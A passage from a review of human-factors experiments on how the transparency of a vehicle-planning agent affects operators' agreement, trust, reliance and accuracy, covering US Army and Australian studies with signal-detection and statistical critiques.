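| Agreement with the complimentary agent | About the same with both displays |
| Ratings of the agent's usefulness and of reliance on it | Much higher with the fullest display |
| Trust | Lowest for the complimentary agent with Levels 1+2 |

In the 2017 account, the agent's critical remarks improved operators' perception of it and their trust in it at both levels of transparency, especially when transparency was low. This fits the last row of the table and is the opposite of what one would expect if operators simply responded better to politeness.

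Participants with the fullest display rated the agent as more useful and said they relied on it more, but they did not agree with it more often when it was complimentary, and they agreed with it less often when it was critical.

### Why criticism may earn more trust than praise

Praise for meeting one requirement usually gives little information about whether a plan is good. Suppose a good plan must meet three requirements, and a plan has an independent 80% chance of meeting each. The chance that it is good is 0.8³, or 51.2%. If the agent picks a requirement at random and reports that the plan meets it, the chance rises to 64%. If the agent instead looks for something to praise, it will find something 99% of the time, and its praise raises the chance only to 51.6%, whereas a report that the plan fails one requirement lowers the chance to zero.

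Operators who saw only the agent's plan and reasons may therefore have had good grounds to trust a complimentary agent less, since they could not tell whether it had checked the other requirements. The fullest display gave operators projections to check the praise against, which may be why trust was not as low with that display.

Criticism is less informative when no plan is perfect. If a plan has ten requirements instead of three, with the same 80% chance of meeting each, it will fail at least one of them 89% of the time. An agent that looks for faults will then find one in nearly every plan, including the better of the two offered. The operator needs to know whether the fault matters and whether the other plan has a worse one.

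This could explain why participants agreed with the critical agent less when they had the fullest display. With Levels 1+2, the operator in the boat search learns that the aircraft can't cover the larger sector. The fullest display might add that the aircraft will cover 90% of it and that the slower plan will take another 20 minutes to begin. The operator could then decide that the criticism is correct but doesn't justify changing the plan. An operator without the projections has less information to weigh against the criticism and may give in to it.

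The result for the fullest display may have less favourable explanations. Participants may have skimmed the longer text and missed the criticism, or the statements of uncertainty may have led them to discount everything from the agent, including good criticism. To distinguish these explanations from the more favourable one, the researchers would need to show that participants dismissed bad criticism more often than good criticism. The performance result provides no evidence of that.

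Praise and criticism here differ in content as well as tone, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of tone. Expressing the same fact in two ways, such as "covers 90% of the sector" and "misses 10% of the sector", would test the wording alone. A group that received the update without any remark would also have helped, since it is unclear whether criticism raised trust or praise lowered it.

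### Agreement is not reliance

Agreement is hard to interpret because an operator who follows a piece of advice may have relied on it or may have intended to do the same thing anyway. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes this objection to agreement measures in general.

The objection applies most strongly to the complimentary agent. If the agent praises the plan the operator has just chosen, the operator agrees by doing nothing. Agreement would then be high with any display, leaving little room for transparency to change it. The lack of change is therefore weak evidence that transparency had no effect on how people used the complimentary agent's remarks.

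A two-step task can do better than this if researchers also score each step. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the cases in which a person's first decision and the software's advice conflict:

| First decision | Advice | The person keeps the decision | The person changes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

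When the first decision and the advice match, nobody can infer reliance at all. Two rates summarise the rest. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first decisions that people correct after right advice:

Relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

Relative self-reliance is the share of right first decisions that people keep despite wrong advice:

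Relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

Suppose two operators each complete eight missions. In four, the agent's advice matches the plan they have already chosen, and they keep it. In the other four, the advice conflicts with their plan, and the agent is right in two and wrong in two. One operator changes plan only when the agent is right, and the other only when it is wrong. Both agree with the agent in six of the eight missions, but the first scores 100% on both rates and the second scores zero on both.

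The Army task needs one more adjustment before these rates would work, because the update can change which plan is better. An operator may choose the right plan, then learn that the current has strengthened and the other plan is now better. If he switches, he may be responding to the update, to the agent's remark about it, or to second thoughts about his first choice. To separate these, researchers could ask for one decision after the update and another after the remark. The difference between the two would measure the remark's influence, but the mission would be longer and less natural.

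Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the same distinction in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, their review of research on people who make decisions with AI advice. They adopt a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. From 729 search results, they kept 22 studies that measured it objectively and excluded several that recorded only accuracy, agreement or how often people switched. Twenty of the 22 used a sequence of decisions, so the Army team's added step suited the question, but measuring agreement alone would not have met the review's standard.

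### Agreement without better performance

If one group agrees with an agent more than another and both perform equally well, the extra agreement has brought no measurable benefit. The arithmetic shows how this can happen. Let r be the probability that the agent's advice is right. If agreement with right advice rises by x percentage points and agreement with wrong advice rises by y, accuracy in a choice between two plans changes by

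r × x − (1 − r) × y

If the agent's remarks are as reliable as its recommendations were in the earlier experiments (62.5%), and agreement rises by 20 points whether the agent is right or wrong, accuracy rises by 5 points, or less than half an extra correct choice in eight missions. A small experiment would almost certainly not detect that difference. At that reliability, accuracy doesn't change if agreement rises by 12 points when the agent is right and by 20 points when it is wrong, since 0.625 × 12 = 0.375 × 20.

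The extra agreement with the less transparent critical agent could reflect a general tendency to give way to criticism, which would lead to worse decisions when the agent is unreliable and better ones when it is reliable. It could also be slightly useful, and the result rules out neither possibility. Operators' greater agreement with the less transparent agent is therefore not a reason for a commander to prefer it.

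The same caution applies to the participants who had the fullest display and agreed with the critical agent less often. They did no better or worse as a result. The lack of improvement is a little surprising, since students in the second experiment made better choices with the fullest display than with reasons alone.

Sample size may account for much of that difference. The second experiment compared each of 53 students with themselves, while this one compared separate groups and had only 26 people in the analysis, or 13 per display if the groups were equal. Even if chance were the only source of variation, a true gain of 0.9 correct choices in eight missions, roughly the size of the second experiment's, would reach significance only about half the time. That probability would be higher with more missions per person and lower if the groups really differed in ability.

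### What people meant by relying on the agent

Ratings of reliance do not measure agreement. Participants with the fullest display could truthfully report relying on the agent more while agreeing with it less, because they may have relied on its information rather than its conclusions. For example, an operator could use the agent's information that the aircraft will cover 90% of the sector as a reason to reject its criticism.

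In Chen and colleagues' terms, the agreement rates measure compliance and the ratings measure self-reported reliance, so the two need not conflict. A direct test would track which parts of the display operators look at before the second decision. Operators who said they relied on the agent because they used its projections should spend time looking at the projections and make worse choices without them.

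The ratings could also reflect how impressive the fuller display looked, since people who think an agent is capable may give it higher ratings on every favourable item. Raees and Papangelis note that people can trust a system highly without assessing its advice, or have to rely on one they don't trust much. Twenty of the 22 studies in their review collected subjective ratings alongside objective measures, which is sensible as long as researchers don't treat the ratings as a substitute for measuring behaviour.

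Agreement and self-rated reliance are therefore useful mainly for explaining changes in proper use or correct rejection, and performance did not change in this experiment.

### How far to trust the numbers

Transparency had a very large effect on ratings of usefulness and reliance, with a partial eta squared of about .65. If 13 people used each display, the average ratings were about 2.5 standard deviations apart, and a typical participant with the fullest display would have rated the agent higher than 99% of those with Levels 1+2. Sampling error can't easily explain this gap, since even the bottom of a rough 95% interval would be about 1.5 standard deviations. But few changes to a display produce such a large difference on a questionnaire, so the experiment would be worth repeating before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

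The statistics in the NATO paper make the size harder to judge. The tests have 26 error degrees of freedom. For separate groups, this figure is the number of people analysed minus the number of groups, so 26 people in four groups should give 22.

There are several ways to arrive at 26, and each implies a different analysis:

- Thirty people in four separate groups, which would mean that the tests included four more people than the paper counts.
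- Twenty-eight people in two groups, each person using both displays.
- Twenty-seven people in a single group that experienced every condition.
- A misprint, perhaps with the number of participants in place of the degrees of freedom.

The discrepancy hardly affects the significance tests. For a comparison between two conditions, F must reach 4.23 to be significant at the 5% level with 26 degrees of freedom, and 4.30 with 22. The discrepancy matters more for the effect size. If each participant used both displays, the analysis would have excluded stable differences between people, and a partial eta squared of .65 could come from a much smaller gap in the ratings than if each participant had used only one.

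The small sample is a bigger problem for the results on agreement. The claim that transparency reduced agreement with the critical agent but not with the complimentary one describes an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other. The 26 participants were split into four groups of six or seven. An interaction compares two differences, so its standard error is twice that of a comparison between the two displays. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a gap between displays of about 1.15 standard deviations. For the same chance of detecting the interaction, the gaps for the two agents would have to differ by about 2.3 standard deviations.

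The low trust in the less transparent complimentary agent may partly reflect who was in that group. With six participants, one person rating the agent 2 instead of 5 on a seven-point scale lowers the group's average by half a point.

The team also reported trends, meaning results with p between .05 and .10. An experiment with two factors produces three tests for each measure, one for each factor and one for their interaction. Five measures (performance, agreement, usefulness, reliance and trust) would give 15 tests. If neither factor had any effect, an average of 1.5 of the 15 p-values would still fall below .10. Trends can suggest what to test next but add little support to a conclusion.

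None of this is unusual for the field. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) found sample sizes from 10 to 176 in 17 experiments on transparency and advised caution about the smaller ones.

The fullest publication of the framing experiment is *Agent transparency in mixed-initiative multi-UxV control* (Wohleber, Stowers and colleagues, 2023), which appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior* six years after the conference report. Its sample and statistics should take precedence wherever they differ from the NATO paper's. The most plausible lesson for station designers from the earlier accounts, and the easiest to try, is that the agent should point out what is wrong with a plan and show how much the problem matters.

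## 2020–2026: tests of the same question in other laboratories

The Army team had scripted all of its experiments, so its findings needed testing by people who would build the task differently. Most such tests came from Australia, where Shayne Loft's group at the University of Western Australia worked with the Defence Science and Technology Group. They kept the Army's format, in which participants choose between two plans.

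In 2021 Bhaskara, who had reviewed the Army's studies, published an experiment with Loft and others whose result contradicted the Army's. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), greater transparency in that experiment made participants more inclined to agree with the agent, less likely to reject its bad plans and worse at telling good plans from bad. In *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a 2021 briefing on the Army's research, Chen cited the experiment as a sign that projections (Level 3) may lead operators to trust an unreliable agent too much.

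*The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment at Tsinghua University in Beijing that used an adapted version of Bhaskara's planning agent. The agent scored each vehicle on travel time, search time and fuel. It always calculated the scores correctly, but its recommendation could still be wrong because the operator received newer information, as in the Army task. Twenty-two undergraduates worked with this agent and with another that kept a vessel on its course. At Level 1, the vehicle display showed only the ranking of the plans, and at Level 2 it also showed how the agent had calculated the scores.

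Accuracy rose from about 75% at Level 1 to 82% at Level 2, and NASA-TLX workload fell from about 42 to 36. The accuracy figures combine the vehicle and vessel tasks, so they don't show whether the students got better at accepting good plans or at rejecting bad ones. Xu and colleagues did not test Level 3, which Chen considers the source of the over-trust in Bhaskara's experiment. Both results could therefore hold if reasons help operators but projections based on old information mislead them.

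### An agent whose explanations can be wrong

The later Australian experiments used a different kind of mission. Two vehicles could each reach a search area, and the better one depended on travel time, risk of discovery and fuel use. Each mission weighted these factors differently. Conditions on a vehicle's path, such as rain, raised or lowered its values on these factors, while conditions elsewhere on the map had no effect.

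In an invented example, travel time carries 80% of the weight. An aircraft needs 20 minutes and a ground vehicle 25, but a storm on the aircraft's path adds 10. The ground vehicle is the right choice, and an agent that misses the storm will recommend the aircraft.

The low-transparency display shows only how much weight the agent gave each quantity. The high-transparency display adds a bar chart of the agent's score for each vehicle, a symbol for every condition the agent took into account, and the amount it added or subtracted for each. In the example, the aircraft's bar would stand at 20 minutes, with a green border to mark it as the better vehicle and no storm symbol above it. The map would still show the storm, so an operator could catch the error by comparing the two.

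This test is harder than the Army's, in which the agent's explanations were accurate even when its plan was wrong. Here a wrong recommendation comes with a wrong explanation, as it might from a faulty real planner. The agent also made harmless mistakes in a tenth of the missions where its advice was right, so students could not rely on rejecting every plan that contained an error.

### The 2024 experiment

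Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tested 131 undergraduates on 200 missions each, 100 with each display. The agent was right in 75% of the missions. Students had 25 seconds to decide, learned after every mission whether they and the agent had been right, and could earn up to 30 Australian dollars for good performance. About half of the students also saw a statement of the agent's confidence. The table averages the results of those who saw it and those who didn't.

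| Measure | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Proper use (good plans accepted) | 86% | 91% |
| Correct rejection (bad plans overridden) | 72% | 73% |
| Overall accuracy (calculated from the rates above) | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Time for correct decisions | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Usability, from 0 to 100 | 57.6 | 61.1 |

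Every measure improved significantly except correct rejection. The fuller display prevented about four mistakes per 100 missions, nearly all of them rejections of good plans. Students still accepted about seven bad plans per 100 missions.

The students faced 3,275 wrong recommendations with each display, enough to clearly show an improvement as large as the first Army experiment's if there had been one.

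The obvious reason for the difference is that the Army's explanations were accurate and these were not. When the agent misses the storm, its chart still supports choosing the aircraft, with a shorter bar and a green border, and the operator has to go back to the map to find out that both are wrong. When the agent is right, the same chart confirms the plan at a glance. A display like this makes it easier to accept a plan in every mission, but it helps operators reject one only if they keep checking.

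Bhaskara's experiment is hard to reconcile with this account. Transparency made people worse at rejecting bad plans, yet her agent's explanations were about as accurate as the Army's if its calculations were right and only its information was out of date, as in Xu and colleagues' adaptation. Accurate reasons may not be enough if the projection based on them is out of date and looks authoritative.

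The 2024 experiment also allows a rough comparison with working without an agent. Before the main task, students did 20 practice missions by hand, chose correctly in about 83% of them and took about 14 seconds for each correct decision. With the low-transparency agent, they were about as accurate and two or three seconds faster. They would probably have improved with more practice anyway, so only the results with the fuller display suggest that the agent made them more accurate.

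### Telling good plans from bad, and leaning towards yes

Signal detection analysis separates two things that the rates of proper use and correct rejection mix together: sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell good advice from bad, and bias, a general leaning to accept or reject advice whatever its quality. The measure of bias is

c = −½ × [z(proper use rate) + z(misuse rate)]

with z as in the formula for d′. If c is zero, the operator accepts bad plans at the same rate as he rejects good ones. A negative c means that he leans towards accepting.

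Suppose that four operators each judge 100 recommendations, 75 of them good and 25 bad.

| Operator | Good plans accepted | Bad plans rejected | d′ | c | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 84% | 84% | 2.0 | 0 | 84 |
| Ben | 93% | 69% | 2.0 | −0.5 | 87 |
| Cleo | 89% | 89% | 2.5 | 0 | 89 |
| Dan | 93% | 84% | 2.5 | −0.25 | 91 |

Ben is no better than Ana at telling good plans from bad. He scores higher only because he says yes more often to an agent that is usually right, and he accepts nearly twice as many bad plans as she does. Cleo judges plans better than Ana, so she scores higher on both good and bad ones. Dan judges plans as well as Cleo but is more inclined to accept them, so he does no better than Ana on bad plans.

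In the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, high transparency on average made students better at telling good plans from bad ones (d′ rose from 1.81 to 2.15) but also more inclined to accept plans (c moved from −0.25 to −0.39). Both changes made students more likely to accept good plans, but their effects on the acceptance of bad plans largely cancelled out.

An increase in bias sounds like a fault, but an operator should lean towards accepting advice that is usually right. If r is the probability that the agent is right, and accepting a bad plan does k times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the best value of c is

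c = ln[k × (1 − r) / r] / d′

With r = 0.75 and the two errors equally harmful (k = 1), the best leaning is −0.61 for the students' sensitivity on the low-transparency display and −0.51 for their sensitivity on the high-transparency display. Their actual leanings were −0.25 and −0.39. They were too reluctant to accept on both displays, but the high-transparency display moved them closer to the best value.

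That assessment depends on how much more harmful it is to accept a bad plan than to reject a good one. The students' bias with the fuller display is best only if accepting a bad plan is about 1.3 times as harmful. If it is five times as harmful, the best c is about +0.24, and operators should lean towards rejecting plans. The students had no reason to weigh the two errors differently, because the feedback treated every wrong choice alike. At a station that controls armed vehicles, the shift towards accepting plans would probably be a disadvantage.

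### Stating the agent's confidence

The Army's second experiment had left it unclear whether showing uncertainty was useful. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tried a simpler way of showing it than the Army's statements of unknowns and assumptions. For 67 of the students, the agent labelled each recommendation "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The experimenters explained that these meant 90% and 60%, and the agent was right in exactly those proportions.

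Students who saw the labels did no better or worse than the others on accuracy, speed, workload, trust or usability. The labels did not make the fuller explanations more useful either, although the researchers had hoped that a low-confidence warning would prompt people to consult the charts when they most needed them.

The students did use the labels, as a comparison of the missions shows.

| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
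|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that were right | 60% | 90% |
| Proper use | 87% | 91% |
| Correct rejection | 74% | 64% |
| Students' accuracy (calculated) | 82% | 88% |
| Accuracy of accepting every plan | 60% | 90% |
| Time for correct decisions | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |
| d′ | 1.87 | 1.80 |

Students accepted more plans when the agent reported high confidence and fewer when it reported low confidence, but their ability to tell good plans from bad hardly changed. Each confidence level appeared in half of the missions, so the opposite shifts in bias balanced out.

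The labels also could have improved accuracy only a little in this task. On highly confident missions, students were right slightly less often than if they had accepted everything. If they had accepted everything on those missions and kept their usual accuracy on the rest, their overall accuracy would have risen by about one percentage point, though the time saved would have been a larger benefit.

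A confidence statement is more useful when low confidence means that the agent is probably wrong. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft contrast their result with a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots used a decision aid for icing on the aircraft. The aid's low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot could do well by rejecting all of it, as some pilots reported doing. That strategy doesn't work well when the advice is right 60% of the time.

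The Army's uncertainty information gives the operator something specific to check, such as how fog will affect an aircraft's speed. This kind of confidence statement, such as "somewhat confident," gives a reason to check but doesn't indicate where to look. It is also much shorter, which may be why it didn't slow operators down, as the Army's fullest display did.

### Why the Australian students decided faster

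The Army found no significant change in response time in its first experiment and slower decisions in its second, whereas the Australian group often found that people were faster with high transparency. The largest effect is in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), where correct decisions took 18.0 seconds with medium transparency and 13.5 seconds with high. Workload also fell, from 57.6 to 53.0 on the NASA-TLX.

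Gegoff and colleagues attributed this to their use of icons and graphs, where other studies had typically used text. That is plausible, but the task matters too. The missions depend on arithmetic, and a chart that already includes the ten-minute storm delay saves the operator a calculation. In the Army task, the explanation was largely text that the student had to match against four messages, so each addition gave the student more to read without saving as much work.

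The choice of comparison display matters even more. In the 2023 experiment, the medium-transparency display showed the agent's final scores without the calculations behind them. Participants also had to judge whether the agent's information was accurate, so those with the medium display had to redo the calculations themselves. The high-transparency display showed the calculations, so participants could check them line by line.

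*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) added a group that received no explanation. The 142 participants were divided into three groups, and each participant did 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without.

| Display | Time for correct decisions | Workload (NASA-TLX) |
|---|---|---|
| No additional information | 14.2 seconds | 51.3 |
| Medium: the system's final scores | 19.9 seconds | 59.3 |
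| High: the scores and the working behind them | 15.7 seconds | 52.9 |

People took nearly six seconds longer with the medium display than with no explanation. The high display was four seconds faster than the medium one but still slower than no explanation. The medium display's partial explanation seems to have been the worst of the three for time and effort, because it gave people figures to verify without the means to verify them. A study that compared only two of the three levels could therefore conclude that transparency saves time or that it adds time, depending on which two it chose.

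The 2024 experiment did find that high transparency saved one second compared with a much barer display. Unlike the 2025 participants, its students did not have to report whether the agent's information was accurate, and they had 25 seconds for each decision instead of 60. Both differences would discourage slow checking.

The Australian decision times also cover only correct decisions. In the 2024 experiment with high transparency, about four out of five correct decisions were acceptances of good plans, so the average is a poor measure of how long people took to find an error. People may have been faster partly because checking was easier and partly because they checked less. Correct rejection did not fall, which suggests that any drop in checking did little harm, but if the display had only made checking easier, people should also have caught more errors.

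### More reliable agents, and busier operators

The Army's agent erred so often that the students probably stayed alert. In 2023, Gegoff and colleagues varied reliability directly, dividing 193 people into four groups that combined medium or high transparency with an agent that was 65% or 90% reliable. Reliability meant that the agent both recommended the right vehicle and gave accurate information. A response counted as proper use only if the participant accepted the right plan and correctly judged whether the information behind it was accurate.

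High transparency protected participants from disuse, meaning the rejection of good plans. With medium transparency, they accepted significantly fewer good plans from the less reliable agent than from the more reliable one, a difference of about one standard deviation. With high transparency, the agent's reliability made no significant difference to their acceptance of good plans. People who have often seen an agent fail can still accept a good plan if the display lets them see that it is good.

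High transparency gave no such protection from misuse. With it, participants rejected 76% of bad plans from the less reliable agent but only 65% from the more reliable one. With medium transparency, participants with the more reliable agent rejected 67%, so the fuller explanation gave them no advantage. Operators of a dependable agent appear to stop reading its explanations closely, which would keep the explanations from helping them catch errors. The evidence is modest because the drop from 76% to 65% was significant on what appears to be a one-sided test, the interaction between transparency and reliability was not significant (p = .12), and each participant with the more reliable agent saw at most 12 wrong recommendations.

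As a remedy, some theorists propose giving operators the information without a recommendation, so that they have to think for themselves. Gegoff and colleagues tested this in a 2025 experiment and found little support for it. Participants chose the right vehicle in 89% of missions with a recommendation and 85% without. Additional information improved accuracy only when a recommendation came with it, though the difference between the two cases was not statistically significant. Participants were slightly better at noticing inaccurate information without a recommendation (94% versus 93%), a difference that was statistically significant but too small to matter much.

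The group also tested transparency under conditions closer to those at a real station. Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft gave participants a second task to do by hand in a 2023 study, and Tatasciore and Loft put participants under time pressure in a 2024 study. High transparency improved sensitivity in both studies, mainly through proper use, but it did not offset the harm done by the second task or the time pressure.

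Higher stakes may encourage people to check an agent's advice. In a similar task, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021, *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*) told participants that a wrong choice on a high-risk mission would cost them more of their bonus. Participants checked the agent's advice more often on those missions and rejected more of its bad plans. A later experiment with the same method found no effect of risk on accuracy, so the 2021 result needs another test.

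### Letting the operator ask for the explanation

People who skim explanations that are always on the screen might read them more carefully when they choose to open them. In *Demand-Driven Transparency For Monitoring Intelligent Agents*, Vered, Howe and colleagues (2018) proposed a display on which the operator requests information about particular parts of the agent's reasoning. They compared it with a sequential display, which shows the operator all of the information in a fixed order. The team, at the University of Melbourne, published the full study in 2020.

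Participants who could ask for information did so on 68% of trials. They decided faster than those with the sequential display and trusted the agent more, with about the same accuracy. The time saving is less impressive because the sequential group had to step through all the information, whether they needed it or not. The comparison shows that letting people request information works better than making them step through it, but not whether it works better than an ordinary display that people can read or ignore.

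In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) compared low transparency, high transparency, and a choice between the two on each mission. In two experiments, students worked with an agent that was right 80% of the time.

In the first experiment, 73 students chose the fuller display on 39% of missions. They chose it mostly for missions that looked hard, which they rated 5.5 for difficulty on a ten-point scale, against 3.9 for the others. In the second, 88 students chose it on 43% of missions; 21 of them never chose it and 12 chose it every time.

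Letting operators choose whether to open an explanation did not make anyone's decisions more accurate than a fixed display did, possibly because people are poor at judging when they need help. An operator about to accept a bad plan that looks easy needs the explanation most, but nothing prompts him to open it. A station that leaves explanations closed until someone asks would therefore save screen space but would not solve the problem of misuse.

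### How the question stands after the 2025 experiments

The two experiments in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* also failed to reproduce the group's main finding. In the first, high transparency raised proper use from 88% to 92% but left sensitivity unchanged, while response bias (c) moved from −0.30 to −0.48. The students became more inclined to accept the agent's advice, but no better at telling good advice from bad. The researchers suspected that the cause was the design, which mixed the two displays within a block and let students study each mission for six seconds before the agent's advice appeared.

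They removed both features for the second experiment. Sensitivity still didn't differ significantly between the three conditions (p = .07), although it was higher with high transparency than with low in a direct comparison. Practice may matter too. The displays made no detectable difference among students doing their first block of 50 missions, but among those doing their last block, students with high transparency were clearly more sensitive, by 0.6 standard deviations. Each of these groups had only about 29 students, so a moderate benefit in the first block could have gone undetected.

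| Experiment | Participants | Displays compared | Proper use | Correct rejection | Time for correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues, 2023 | 193 | Medium and high | 88% to 94% | No significant change | 18.0 to 13.5 seconds |
| Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024 | 131 | Low and high | 86% to 91% | No significant change | 11.7 to 10.7 seconds |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025, first experiment | 73 | Low and high | 88% to 92% | No significant change | No significant change |
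| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025, second experiment | 88 | Low and high | Higher | No significant change | Faster |

Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled six of the group's experiments, including the two with weak results, using a method that allows the true effect to vary between experiments. On average, high transparency raised proper use, sensitivity, trust and usability, sped up correct decisions, and lowered workload. It also made participants more inclined to accept advice and did not improve correct rejection.

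This pooled result is the best estimate available for this kind of task, and its pattern is consistent. However, one group ran all six experiments, with students, on nearly the same missions and with the same style of chart. Pooling them reduces the effect of chance but not the effect of peculiarities of the task. If something about the bar charts makes errors hard to see, all six experiments share that problem.

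Broader reviews agree with these experiments on accuracy and are more favourable on most other measures. Systematic reviews by van de Merwe and colleagues and by Bhaskara and colleagues concluded that transparency generally helps people work with automation. According to a 2025 paper, *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens found a large gain in accuracy, a medium gain in speed and better situation awareness, but also a significant rise in people's dependence on the automation.

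The rise in dependence in the meta-analysis matches the Australian results, but the large gain in accuracy looks high compared with theirs. In the 2024 experiment, sensitivity rose by between 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations, which is a small to medium gain. One reason may be that the meta-analysis counts very different things as transparency, including raw data, instructions about how an algorithm works, and the agent's ratings of its own confidence. Confidence ratings alone gave no benefit in the 2024 experiment, so a designer can't use a pooled average to decide which of these to build.

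The Army's two findings on correct rejection therefore remain unusual. The clearest improvement in catching bad plans came from its first experiment, in which the agent was often wrong, its explanations were true, and the students had time to compare them with a few messages. Results may also depend on who the operators are. Chen's briefing describes a comparison of participants from the United States, Taiwan and Turkey in which the effect of transparency on compliance varied with culture. In that comparison, the Taiwanese participants were more inclined to accept recommendations from an agent that did not explain itself.

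The largest gap in the evidence concerns experienced operators. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft note that studies with experts in realistic simulations of driving, nuclear plant control and ship navigation have generally found that transparency improves performance. But experts in such settings often supervise automation, stepping in when necessary, and rarely judge a series of isolated recommendations, whereas an IMPACT operator does both.
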